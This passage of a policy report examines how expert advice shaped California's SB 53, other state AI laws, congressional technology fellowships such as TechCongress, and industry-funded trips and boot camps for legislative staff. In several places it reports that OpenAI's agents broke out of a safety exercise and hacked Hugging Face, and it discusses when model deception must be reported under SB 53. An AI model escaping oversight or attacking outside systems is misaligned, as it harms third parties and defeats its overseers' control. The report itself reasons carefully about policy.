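| Safety plan | Publish it, follow it and take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish it and follow it | Strong for publication |
| Report on each new model | Compliance statement to the attorney general | Public report before or at release | Strong |
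| Outside checks | Audit every year from 2026 | Describe any use of outside evaluators | Weak: it wanted more outside evaluation |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk; the public can also report | Strong for the public channel |
| Whistleblowers | All employees and some contractors | Employees who handle the risk of serious incidents | General support for protection |
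| Shutdown | Required for models the developer controls | Not required | None |
| Cluster customers | Operators must identify them | Not required | None |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation | None |

The report's influence on SB 53 is clearest in the law's yearly review. The state's Department of Technology must consider the three practical tests that Bommasani and colleagues proposed for any threshold: whether developers can tell before training that they are covered, how complicated this is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. The law's opening findings also name the working group, and one finding repeats a principle from the report almost word for word. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) likewise concluded that SB 53 adopts key elements of the report.

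Other parts of SB 53 that look like the experts' work were already in Wiener's SB 1047. These are published safety plans, whistleblower protection, incident reports and a way to update the threshold. The experts' report may have helped them survive.

### Better advice, or a smaller demand?

A rival explanation is that SB 53 became law because it required less of developers. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that legislators weakened it after industry lobbying and gave up provisions on safety and liability. Comparing the texts supports this, since SB 53 omits SB 1047's duty of care, annual audit, shutdown capability and large fines. For a model that cost $100 million in computing, a first violation could have cost a developer $10 million under SB 1047, but costs at most $1 million under SB 53. Developers with revenue below $500 million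 still have a few duties under SB 53, such as reporting incidents, but its penalty clause does not apply to them.

The two explanations overlap, because the experts emphasised transparency, which companies find cheaper than liability. They are easiest to separate where following the report would have burdened the industry. The report recommended safe harbours for independent researchers, which SB 53 omits. It also recommended more third-party evaluation, but the law lets a company report that it used none. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, found that late amendments narrowed the group of employees who qualify for whistleblower protection. The report therefore seems to have shaped the law's contents, but the law's smaller demands on companies probably better explain why it passed. The report also gave Newsom a respectable reason to sign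 a bill from the senator whose earlier one he had vetoed.

It is harder to credit the working group with clearing up misunderstandings. By August 2024, a month before Newsom appointed the group, legislators had already corrected the bill's impossible shutdown duty, its unlimited liability for altered models and its demand to rule out dangers before training. Hostile critics, companies and the bill's own supporters had cleared up those misunderstandings during an ugly public argument. The group's advice mostly concerned policy choices.

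### SB 53 in its first year

The law took effect on 1 January 2026. Its clearest test so far was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Pho (2026) reported in September, in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, that the law did not apply to the attack. Wiener called that a mistake.

The definition of a "critical safety incident" explains the gap. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Property damage counts only as part of a catastrophe, which means more than $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Deception by a model can count without any injury, but only if the model deceives its own developer, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. An AI system can therefore hack a company without its developer having to tell the state. SB 1047 would probably have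 required a report of such a hack within 72 hours, because it covered a model acting on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if no one was hurt.

The experts are partly responsible for this. They advised the state to start with "a tightly defined set of harms", because too many reports can bury the important ones. They also recommended revising the criteria regularly and suggested letting agencies widen them themselves. Legislators adopted a narrow set of harms but neglected the advice about updating it. The yearly review covers the definitions of a frontier model and its developers, but not the definition of an incident, so the legislature will have to change that itself.

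Little else is known about how the law is working. Companies send the state's Office of Emergency Services their incident reports and their assessments of risks from internal use, and both are exempt from public records requests. The office must start producing anonymised summaries in January 2027, and the Department of Technology's first recommendations on the threshold are due by then. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study co-written by Cuéllar and other members of the working group, argues that how California applies the law will matter well beyond the state.

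California has already begun to restore some of what it left out. In 2026 it adopted laws that set standards for independent audits of AI, which the governor's office describes as the first in the country (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). The attorney general and a state senator have also proposed "speed limits" on AI development (CBS News, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*).

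### Other states

New York and Illinois have also enacted laws built on transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The similarity is partly deliberate. Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* describes a private group on the messaging app Signal, "Frontier AI Legislators", where nine lawmakers from seven states share bill text and compare what lobbyists tell them. Alex Bores, a member of New York's State Assembly, founded it after noticing that lobbyists sometimes told different people different things.

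The group affected at least one bill. New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, had a section on outside audits that Bores and his co-sponsor thought had become too weak. Other members feared that lobbyists elsewhere would treat it as the most any state should ask for, so the sponsors took it out and saved the subject for a later bill. This is the members' own account, and all nine are Democrats. Comparing notes can expose a lobbyist who changes the story from state to state, but it won't reveal a technical mistake that everyone in the group shares.

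Colorado, which has a member in the group, based its AI Act of 2024 on how AI is used instead of on compute. The act gives developers and users of AI a duty of care to prevent discrimination in important decisions such as hiring and lending. It can cover even a logistic regression that takes a laptop a few seconds to train. Bommasani and colleagues mention the law in one sentence and slightly misstate its aim as preventing "algorithmic decision-making" itself, which would be far more drastic than preventing discrimination.

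Regulating uses of AI avoids the problem of a threshold that goes out of date, but it affects many more businesses and so creates more opponents. A state task force reported in early 2025 without settling the main disputes, including what the duty of care should require and how far to exempt small companies. Its members disagreed mostly about who should pay to prevent discrimination, a question that machine learning experts are no better placed than others to answer. An attempt to amend the law failed that spring, and in August 2025 legislators postponed its start from February 2026.

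This fits a broader pattern described in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, which combines a survey of 129 state legislators with case studies from Colorado, Idaho and Illinois, all from before the 2024 law. Republicans and Democrats cooperated easily on AI at first, partly because they deferred to academics both parties trusted. Cooperation became harder as lobbying grew more coordinated and legislators moved on to stronger rules. Only about 2% of invited legislators answered the survey, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI, but the case studies suggest the same pattern.

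## Fellowships that place technologists in the US Congress

Around 2013, Travis Moore, then legislative director for the congressman Henry Waxman, had to work out Waxman's position on a cybersecurity bill. Nobody in Congress could answer his technical questions, so he asked a big technology company, which made him "deeply uncomfortable". Moore went on to start a fellowship that places technologists in Congress. He told the story of the bill in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023), a Politico article about such programmes.

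Moore's nonprofit, TechCongress, pays technologists to work in congressional offices for about a year. Khan's *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections* reports that it has placed nearly 140 of them since 2015. Moore hopes that offices will see how useful the fellows are and then hire technologists with their own money.

### How TechCongress works

Applicants to TechCongress write two essays and a policy memo. Reviewers read the first round without seeing names, then hold two interviews and check references. The process takes eight to ten weeks, according to TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources*. Reviewers look for technical ability and skill at explaining technology to people who don't know it. Applicants don't need government experience.

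The fellowship pays far less than AI companies do. For 2027, fellows with at least eight years' experience will get $100,600 for the year, and those with two to six years will get $6,500 a month for ten months, an annual rate of $78,000 (TechCongress, 2026).

TechCongress fellows spend their first three weeks in training. They learn how committees divide up subjects, how to write a memo for a member of Congress and how to plan a hearing. They also visit universities, campaign groups and technology companies. Former fellows teach some sessions. In January 2026, B Cavello, who had worked for Senator Ron Wyden, took the new class through a legislative effort on algorithmic accountability, according to TechCongress. Fellows then spend about three weeks interviewing with offices. TechCongress makes introductions, but each fellow decides which office to join. Once there, fellows report to a senior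 aide and do much the same work as other staff.

Nine of the 15 fellows in *Where They're Serving*, TechCongress' list of 2026 placements, have AI in their portfolios. Eight of the 15 work for Democrats, six for Republicans and one for the House Appropriations Committee, a split that roughly fits the programme's promise to serve both parties equally.

TechCongress accepts no money from technology companies or other corporations, and no single funder may supply more than 25% of its budget, according to its *About Us* page. It was less strict at first, when LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman provided its initial funding. It later turned to foundations such as Knight and Ford.

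Two other programmes do similar work. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has sent scientists to Congress and federal agencies for about 50 years, and placed more than 270 in 2023. That autumn it added six fellows to work only on AI in the Senate. Wood (2025) reports that it chose six AI fellows for Congress from more than 230 candidates for 2025–26. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which started in 2022, places specialists in AI and biosecurity in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks.

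### The 2018 evaluation

*TechCongress and Public Interest Technology* (Shorr, 2018), an evaluation for TechCongress, is the most detailed account of what fellows do. Shorr interviewed ten fellows from the first three classes and seven of the senior aides who had supervised them (four Democrats and three Republicans). He asked the fellows which tools they had used to influence policy.

| Activity | Fellows who used it (of 10) |
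|---|---|
| Letters to agencies or companies | 7 |
| Preparing hearings | 6 |
| Meetings in the office | 5 |
| Roundtables | 3 |
| Internal memos and reports | 3 |
| Bills | 2 |
| Resolutions | 1 |
| Amendments | 1 |
| Commissioning studies | 1 |
| Finding information quickly | 1 |

Fellows can quickly learn to write letters, and a letter can embarrass a company or an agency into acting, though one fellow thought an office that really cared about an issue should legislate. The number for bills is low partly because five of the ten fellows were only in their third month when Shorr interviewed them, and even a full year is a short time for a bill. TechCongress tells applicants that fellows rarely get a law passed.

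Fellows and supervisors both said fellows were especially useful in meetings with lobbyists and other visitors, where Shorr calls them "polite-but-firm bullshit detectors". If a company says it can't delete a user's data, for instance, an aide with a law degree may have to accept the claim, while an engineer can ask how the database works. Moore had lacked this help. However, Shorr doesn't describe any claim that a fellow disproved, so it is hard to tell how often this happened.

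Two of the fellows' stories come closer to showing an effect on policy. One fellow noticed in the first month that an agency had not updated privacy protections as the law required. Another called offices that were promoting technology proposals the fellow considered misguided, and sometimes talked them out of it. The second story is the evaluation's best example of a technologist stopping a possible mistake before it became a rule, but Shorr doesn't identify the proposals, so readers can't judge whether the fellow was right.

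The fellows also had misunderstandings. One at first thought that colleagues who spent all day in conversation were only pretending to work, but eventually realized that the colleagues were weighing competing views before advising someone powerful. A supervisor said that fellows often lacked a "political filter", meaning that they would find an improvement to a policy without asking whether voters at home would notice it.

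One of the fellows with the most policy experience doubted that engineering was what mattered. "I'm an activist more than a technologist," this fellow said, crediting an advocate's skill at breaking a problem into pieces small enough to act on. This view has some merit, since most engineers know far more about technology than an office can use. But technical knowledge also has to fit the issue, and an expert in encryption may know little about how to test a hiring tool for bias. Another fellow disagreed with two other fellows over an issue in his own specialty, which made him warier of giving advice outside it.

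The evaluation can't show whether any of this improved the laws. Shorr had no comparison group, and the offices that took fellows were already unusual. Seven of the ten placements came about because of the member's committee work, so many of these offices would have been dealing with technology anyway. He writes that the project did not focus on "judging performance or probing for weakness". He took the programme's success as evident from its placements, its reputation and the satisfaction of fellows and offices, and put suggestions about how TechCongress runs in a separate confidential report. Nobody compared the text of a bill before and after a fellow worked on it. Trials that pair researchers with congressional offices are a better way to measure an effect.

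Two fellows had become permanent staff, in the offices of Wyden and Senator Brian Schatz. This is harder to dismiss than supervisors' satisfaction in interviews, because an office pays its staff from its own budget.

### The Zuckerberg hearings

While Shorr was doing his interviews, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified before Congress about how the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had used the company's data. Shorr thought many members questioned Zuckerberg ineffectually, and he presented the hearings as proof that Congress needed people like the fellows. A fellow who had helped prepare one member was disappointed by the roughly ten hours of testimony and blamed "the lack of in-house technical capacity", though the fellow considered their own office an exception.

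Ignorance surely explains some of the poor questions. But each member had only a few minutes, which makes it hard to pursue an evasive answer, and some may have cared more about appearing on the evening news. The fellow was also judging their own work. The transcripts are public, so a researcher could hide the names and have engineers rate the questions from offices with and without a fellow, but Shorr didn't do this. TechCongress' *our impact* lists helping to organise the Senate hearing with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, among its fellows' achievements, but includes no claim that senators questioned him any better.

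### Technologists who don't know the rules

An engineer who moves into policy may still know little about existing policy. In *Perceptions of AI Ethics Policies Among Scientists and Engineers in Policy-Related Roles*, Weichert, Zhu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people who had made this move, recruited through the alumni of a National Academies fellowship and through other participants. They asked each person about current efforts to make AI ethical and who was behind them.

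Thirteen were generally familiar with such efforts, but only nine could name a specific document or initiative. Together they named 21, ten of which came from one person. Only one person mentioned a particular bill in Congress, and he had forgotten the details. An employee of NIST, the US standards agency, said he would like the agency to set up a framework for thinking about AI, although it had already published one, the AI Risk Management Framework.

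Weichert and colleagues conclude that he didn't know about his own agency's framework. That seems likely, though he may have wanted something broader. Open questions also test what comes to mind more than what people know, and the study has no lawyers or career officials to compare with the engineers. All the interviews took place before October 2023, when AI policy was much newer. Still, most of the 15 knew their own agency's work and not much beyond it. A fellow with the same gap in knowledge could explain exactly how a model works and still help write a bill that duplicates an existing rule.

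Fellows can learn about policymaking on the job. Serena Booth, a computer scientist who now teaches at Brown University, advised the Senate Banking Committee as an AAAS fellow. In *Lessons Learned as an AI Policy Advisor in the United States Senate* (Booth), she explains the difference between legislation and regulation to other AI researchers, and says that what she learned there influences her research.

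### One fellow's bill

Clauses in a bill are hard to trace to a fellow because bills carry the names of members and offices rarely publish their staff's memos. TechCongress says its fellows helped to pass laws on open government data and on imports made with forced labour, but neither law regulates AI. A better documented case since 2023 is the Consumers LEARN AI Act, which the AI researcher Kiri Wagstaff worked on as an AAAS fellow for Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona. Wagstaff writes in *Artificial Intelligence Policy and Literacy Work* that she helped to research and draft the bill and find supporters for it.

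The bill directs the Secretary of Commerce to write a national strategy for teaching consumers about AI and to run a public campaign in several languages. According to Wagstaff's (2026) slides on the bill, people would learn what AI can and can't do, where they may encounter it in daily life, and how to protect their privacy and avoid deception. The bill also covers specific uses such as personal finance and healthcare recommendations.

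Kelly's office first had to find a Republican to lead the bill with him. Wagstaff (2025) lists the answers that other offices gave. One pointed out that Kelly was not on the Commerce committee, one was busy with a different AI topic, one asked whether the bill could cost nothing, and another might co-sponsor it but didn't want to lead. None of these answers depended on a fact about AI, which supports the view of the fellow who credited activism. Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota eventually agreed, and he and Kelly introduced the bill on 30 July 2024. It didn't pass in that Congress, and supporters introduced it again in the next one.

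Wagstaff helped turn an idea into legal text, but she worked in a team and doesn't say which words were hers. The bill was also easy to write well, because it gives orders to one government department and requires nothing of companies. It needed no threshold for training compute and no test for bias, so it can't show whether a technologist's involvement would have prevented a demand for error-free data.

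### Who pays the fellows?

Kelly's office was one of the six that hosted AAAS's first AI fellows. Bordelon reported in December 2023 that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had supplied about 35% of the programme's money. The idea for the programme came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was advising both Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI. He suggested it to the head of AAAS over dinner in July 2023, then asked friends at the companies to contribute. The fellows were in the Senate by October.

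Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called this a conflict of interest and compared it to big banks paying for staff on the Banking Committee. AAAS replied that the companies had no say in who became a fellow or where the fellows worked. Mundie said he had acted on his own initiative, and that people who want to make good policy should talk to those building the technology.

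Nothing in the record suggests that the companies influenced Wagstaff's bill. The bill would have the government educate consumers instead of making companies change their products, which could raise suspicion, but a campaign that warns people about AI's limitations would be an odd thing for the companies to seek.

The dispute over Horizon was about ideas as well as money. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of Horizon's fellows. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, is financed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Horizon fellows were working for several of the senators leading work on AI, including Richard Blumenthal,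 who wanted to require companies to get a licence to develop advanced AI.

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that this network would shift attention from bias and privacy to licences that only big companies could afford. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who leads the Brown centre that scores AI bills, called the focus on catastrophe "speculative science fiction". Open Philanthropy answered that rules for the most powerful models would burden the richest companies most, and that neither it nor its grantees were motivated by money. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the fellowship had no policy goals, did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk and did not steer them to particular offices.

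Keeping funders out of hiring prevents a company from placing an employee in a senator's office, but it does less to prevent a programme from attracting people who already think like its funder, which is closer to what von Knebel calls cultural capture. In a document updated in August 2022, Open Philanthropy said that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, although it also said that candidates need not hold any particular worldview.

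Whether licensing would favour big companies depends on the details. A licence for every developer would, but a law can exempt small ones, as California's SB 53 later did from most of its duties. The charge that the dangers are science fiction has become less convincing since OpenAI's agents broke out of a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face. A funder can still have a conflict of interest, because it can be right about a danger and also gain from a particular remedy. Politico showed that the fellows had access to important offices, but it didn't identify any clause that a fellow had written to suit a funder. Blumenthal's office wouldn't say whether its fellow was working on the licensing plan.

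Moore used the dispute to point out his own programme's rules, and said that applicants who wanted to work only on AI were "a red flag". Within a year, TechCongress was advertising a fellowship that would place only AI specialists in federal agencies, to help carry out President Biden's executive order on AI (TechCongress' *ai security fellowship*). The two positions are mostly compatible, since an agency with a specific technical job needs a specialist more than a senator's office does. But the plan depended heavily on that order, which President Trump revoked a few months after the fellowships were due to start.

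Critics and defenders mostly agree that the fellowships exist because Congress pays for few technical staff of its own, leaving others to fund them. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Bordelon that fellows usually leave within a year or two and take their knowledge with them. In June 2026 he was still arguing for permanent staff, asking in Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* why Congress relies on the private sector for expertise it could simply hire.

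### From fellows to staff

Some offices have hired fellows, as Moore hoped. By the end of 2025, 35 of TechCongress's 130 fellows (27%) had moved into full-time jobs in Congress, according to TechCongress's *From Fellows to Staffers*. Moore said in 2023 that two-thirds of fellows wanted to remain in Congress and just under a third did so. TechCongress says that over two-thirds stay in "the public sector", but elsewhere it reports that about a third go to government, a third to charities and think tanks, and a third back to industry. These figures agree only if the public sector includes charities and think tanks.

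The jobs also cover more subjects than the fellowships do. One fellow from 2025 now handles labour, trade, consumer protection and telecommunications for Representative Jan Schakowsky, as well as emerging technologies. Such a range is normal in a small office, but it leaves less time to read technical standards.

In October 2026, Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, announced that he would hire a fellow to work only on AI in his personal office from the start of the next Congress. Irwin (2026), in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer*, found no other House member who had directly recruited someone for AI alone. Moran told her that in every other office, whoever covers AI also covers other subjects. Members usually get technical knowledge through committee staff, and Moran has a particular need for a fellow because he doesn't sit on the committees that handle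 the main AI bills.

Moran had already written a timely bill without such a person. In June 2026, he introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would require leading AI companies to report security breaches and dangerous capabilities. About a month later, OpenAI revealed the attack on Hugging Face. According to Irwin, no other bill in Congress would have required the company to disclose it. Moran is looking for someone with expertise in AI, policy research or national security, so the new fellow may not be a technologist.

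## Company tours and boot camps for legislative staff

A fellowship places a technologist in one congressional office for about a year. Tours and boot camps take aides to meet technologists for a few days, which reaches more offices and costs far less per person. In May 2026, for example, an industry nonprofit spent $1,774 on flights, a hotel and meals for a House committee lawyer to see chip factories, a supercomputer and an Amazon warehouse around Austin, Texas.

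Trade groups and nonprofits close to them pay for most company tours for legislative staff. They invite aides who work on technology, and the companies show their products. *Software.org Leads Bicameral and Bipartisan Staff Trip to San Francisco on AI* describes a tour on which the software industry's BSA Foundation took senior aides to seven companies. Adobe demonstrated creative tools, Microsoft showed its flight simulator, and IBM presented its AI principles, which favour "precise regulation".

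Universities usually pay for boot camps, and professors do most of the teaching. Stanford runs the best-known one. Johns Hopkins taught about 50 congressional staffers in Washington in July 2024, and Princeton held sessions that May and June, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Boot Camps Offer to Help Congress Navigate New Technology* (2024). Think tanks have copied the idea. The R Street Institute's *Congressional Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* is a six-week course for staff who want to look at AI "through a market-oriented lens".

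Startup events work the other way round. A trade association brings founders to a parliament, where they tell legislators how rules affect small companies.

### How many trips?

LegiStorm (2024), a company that tracks congressional disclosures, counted 24 privately funded trips in 2022 that listed AI as a purpose, about 80 in 2023, and 89 in 2024 by summer. It seems to count each traveller as a separate trip, because all 24 trips in 2022 were to Stanford's first AI boot camp, which 24 aides attended. The 2024 figure predates that August's boot camp, which drew another 27.

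Spending grew faster than the number of trips. Sponsors had spent nearly $500,000 by that summer, over $350,000 more than in all of 2023. The average cost per trip rose from less than $1,900 to about $5,600, probably in part because some aides now went to Ireland and Italy.

Newer totals cover travel on every subject without separating out AI, so they can't show whether AI travel has kept growing. Newsday, also using LegiStorm's data, reported about 3,300 privately funded House trips since January 2024, costing more than $19.9 million. JNS's *Israel tops list of privately funded congressional travel destinations in 2026* (2026) put spending at about $1.62 million for the first four months of 2026.

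### What sponsors must disclose

House rules ban most gifts from lobbyists but let private groups pay for travel connected to official duties, as Sludge's *How Lobbyists Wine and Dine Members of Congress Despite Gift Ban* (2024) explains. Trips can last no more than seven days and need advance approval from the House Ethics Committee.

The forms that Stanford completed, filed with the House Clerk's *Sponsor Post-Travel Disclosure Form*, show the steps required for a sponsored trip. At least 30 days before departure, the traveller must send the House Ethics Committee a form completed by the sponsor. The sponsor must list everyone it has invited and explain why, attach an hourly agenda, and declare whether anyone else gave money for the trip. Aides must explain how the trip relates to their jobs, and the member of Congress who employs them must sign. After the trip, the sponsor has 10 days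 to report what it spent, and the traveller has 15 days to file the papers for publication. The committee can be lenient about deadlines. When Representative Jim McGovern applied late for a trip to Spain in 2025, the House Ethics Committee (2025) approved it but told him to be on time in future.

Sponsors that employ a registered lobbyist, other than universities, face stricter limits. They can pay only for a one-day event, with at most two nights' lodging, and their lobbyists may have almost no part in arranging the trip.

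A trade group can avoid the one-day limit by having a separate nonprofit sponsor the trip, since the sponsor must state on the form whether it employs lobbyists, but not whether its parent does. The sponsor must also declare any money intended to finance the trip, but apparently not general donations from companies. The Howard Center for Investigative Journalism's *Planes, trains and luxury stays*, a nine-month investigation of House travel, concluded that reforms meant to limit lobbyists' role in these trips were not working. According to IRE's *Student-built database shows lawmakers skirting travel rules*, nonprofits with close ties to lobbyists, including the Consumer Technology Association, had become leading sponsors.

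### Three days in Austin

The ITI Institute, a nonprofit, organised and paid for the Austin trip. Its parent, the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), lobbies for technology companies. The institute invited 77 House aides who worked on subjects such as AI, semiconductors and export controls. Ten people went, according to the House Clerk's *Sponsor Post-Travel Disclosure Form* (2026), which lists 12 confirmed participants but notes that two did not attend. The table follows the final agenda, leaving out bus rides and the hotel breakfast.

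| Time | Host | What the aides saw or discussed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tuesday 26 May** | | |
| 5:45–7:00 pm | Google | Chips, data centres, AI and driverless cars |
| 7:15–9:15 pm | ITI Institute | Dinner with speakers from Nvidia, Zoom and ITI |
| **Wednesday 27 May** | | |
| 8:00–8:45 am | University of Texas | A supercomputer used by researchers |
| 8:55–9:55 am | Schneider Electric | Energy management at a football stadium |
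| 10:15–11:35 am | Dell | Business computing and an AI lab |
| 11:55 am–1:15 pm | Round Rock Express baseball club | Lunch, and automated calling of balls and strikes |
| 1:30–2:15 pm | Amazon | Robots in a warehouse |
| 2:35–3:55 pm | Applied Materials | A factory for chip-making equipment |
| 4:15–4:55 pm | University of Texas | Robots for healthcare and manufacturing |
| 6:05–8:00 pm | Cisco | Dinner, and the security of AI systems |
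| **Thursday 28 May** | | |
| 9:30–11:40 am | AMD | Laboratories for testing chips |
| 12:20–2:40 pm | Samsung | Lunch and a chip factory |

The aides' flight landed back in Washington at 9:10 that evening. One chief of staff had skipped the whole of Wednesday's programme.

The aides spent 85 minutes of nearly 17 hours of scheduled sessions with university researchers. Eleven of the 34 listed speakers had jobs in policy, public affairs or government relations, including all four at Google. But AMD sent its chief technology officer, and several companies sent engineers or factory managers. Nobody on the list came from a regulator, a union or a campaign group.

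John Lin, a senior counsel for the House Energy and Commerce Committee, wrote in his filing with the House Clerk (2026) that the trip would teach him about the uses of AI and "inform my work" on legislation and oversight. It probably did teach him something, and an aide who has toured a chip factory should find it easier to judge a bill on export controls or semiconductor subsidies. But none of the session descriptions mentions testing a model for dangerous abilities or a hiring tool for bias, and a demonstration mainly shows that a product works on an example its maker chose.

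### The draft bill a week later

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would require AI developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. For three years, it would also block states from regulating how AI models are developed, but not how people use them.

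Shaw (2026), in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, linked the draft to the trip, but the disclosures don't support the headline. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) names the six members of Congress who released the draft, and none of them had an aide on the trip. The ITI Institute had invited aides to three of them, including two who work for Obernolte. Shaw's count of a dozen travellers also includes Representative Valerie Foushee's legislative director, one of the two people who stayed behind. Shaw still had good reason to look into a link, because ITI and its members had lobbied for a federal law that would override state rules, and ITI's chief executive praised the draft.

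The timing is weak evidence too. Shaw writes that the draft came out four days after the aides returned, but the group flew home on 28 May, a week before the release. One aide had permission to stay until 31 May, which may explain the difference. A 269-page draft is unlikely to have been written in either period. Roll Call described it as "long-expected" and reported that Trahan had already been criticized over blocking state laws. Earlier that week, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants stronger AI rules, had started an advertising campaign against the idea in her state. So the most contested part of the draft was a public issue before anyone outside Congress had the text.

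The draft doesn't closely match what the industry wanted, either. According to Shaw, ITI's members wanted voluntary safety standards and limited liability, but the draft has heavy fines and would require outside audits twice a year. The industry may still have influenced the bill, because its companies had been pressing Congress for a federal law for years and didn't need a trip to Austin to do it. Whether to block state laws is also mainly a question of who should make the rules, and knowing more about AI doesn't settle that.

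No public evidence shows that the trip changed the draft. Showing that would require a version from before 26 May, a clause that changed afterwards, and preferably an email or a witness connecting the change to Austin. The trip may matter more for later amendments, because three of the travellers were lawyers for Energy and Commerce who could advise members for years. Two of the three worked for the subcommittee that Shaw says oversees AI.

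Even a change made after June would be hard to attribute to the trip. Obernolte and Trahan released the text to gather comments from companies, researchers and the public, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that House members introduced a narrower bill drawn from that text in July, proposing audits and transparency reports for developers of the most advanced models. Differences between the two texts could result from the three days in Texas, the seven weeks of public argument, or both.

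### The Innovative Future Collective

Ties between lobbyists and a sponsor are easier to document at the Innovative Future Collective, a nonprofit founded in December 2024. It has taken House and Senate aides to San Francisco, Los Angeles, New York and London, where they stayed in a five-star hotel. *AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers Around the Country on Luxury Trips* (Moore, 2026) lists Meta, Amazon and the defence companies Palantir and Anduril among the hosts.

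A political fundraising firm that works for Senate Democrats set up the collective. Twelve of the 15 members of its advisory committee are current or recent corporate lobbyists, and at least six of those have lobbied for AI companies such as OpenAI or for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Microsoft's general manager for US public policy is also an adviser. Some of the advisers lobby for companies that have paid for attack ads against Democrats, including Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law.

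The collective says its trips let lawmakers "directly witness AI's capabilities", which could well correct false beliefs about what the technology can do. But with such a committee, the collective has little reason to arrange a visit to somebody whom an AI system has wrongly refused a job. Moore found that it publishes little about what aides hear on its trips, so it is hard to tell whether they get product demonstrations or arguments against state laws. Moore (2025) had found in an earlier article, *Congressional Staff Mingled With AI Giants Over Summer Break*, that watchdog groups were usually missing from the agendas of industry tours.

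Advocates of stricter rules also pay for travel. The trip to Spain that McGovern applied to join was a five-day AI conference for members of Congress, which the Aspen Institute ran with a grant from the Center for Responsible Innovation. According to the paperwork, the center played no part in organising or conducting the conference, but its president, Brad Carson, spoke on a panel about energy and gave recommendations for US policymakers in the closing session. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Palantir also spoke, and the group's schedule included a visit to Google's cybersecurity centre in Málaga.

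Carson is also president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which ran the advertisements aimed at Trahan. Obernolte was on the guest list for Spain, though the filing doesn't show whether he went. The invitation evidently didn't win his agreement, since a year later he released the draft with the ban on state laws, which Carson called a "generational mistake".

### Stanford's boot camp

Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) has held its Congressional Boot Camp every August since 2022. It pays for flights, lodging and meals, and seeks mid-level and senior aides from both parties. It doesn't accept congressional fellows because the camp is meant for permanent staff, according to Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on AI* (2026). LegiStorm's *Stanford's AI boot camp continues to welcome congressional staffers* reports that the first three camps had 24, 32 and 27 participants,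 split almost evenly between the parties.

The 2025 camp cost about as much per person as the Austin trip, but the teaching was very different. Stanford spent $1,702 on one House committee aide, according to the House Clerk's *Sponsor Post-Travel Disclosure Form* (2025). On the first day, Peter Norvig, co-author of the standard AI textbook, spent 45 minutes on basics such as neural networks and gradient descent, the method that adjusts a model's parameters during training. Hour-long sessions on data, chips, safety and agents followed. The second day covered healthcare, education, government and robotics. The third included national security, energy, AI-generated media and a session on governance with Rishi Bommasani, who co-wrote California's expert report.

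Several of those sessions covered subjects that AI laws get wrong. The hour on data explained how hard it is to collect and clean, and how bias remains in it. An aide who had heard this would be less likely to ask a company for data "free of errors". This is the best argument for the organisers' view, as stated by Stanford HAI (2023): "To effectively regulate AI, Congress must first understand it."

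Five of the camp's roughly 45 speakers worked for companies or investors, including Google, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI, whose chief financial officer spoke at the keynote dinner. The syllabus also advertised civil society leaders, but no speaker is listed as belonging to a campaign group. The final timetable leaves out the three-hour crisis simulation that was in the course description.

Stanford declared itself the sole sponsor of the 2025 camp. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation provided most of the money for the 2023 camp, according to Best of AI's *Stanford University just schooled Congress on AI*, a summary of a press report. Russell Wald, then HAI's policy director, said his division took no corporate funding. That makes the camp more independent than a company tour, but professors have interests too, and a university that teaches Congress why computing power matters may also hope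 for public money to buy it.

### Founders in Parliament

In 2026, 36 founders and startup leaders from 30 British companies went to Westminster to meet MPs, members of the House of Lords and officials. The association ACT organised the visit as part of its Global App Economy Conference, which has brought small technology companies together with policymakers for nearly two decades. Tech.eu's *UK startups enter UK parliament with hope for change* lists what they wanted, including easier access to finance, cheaper patent disputes, protection for strong encryption and clearer rules on AI.

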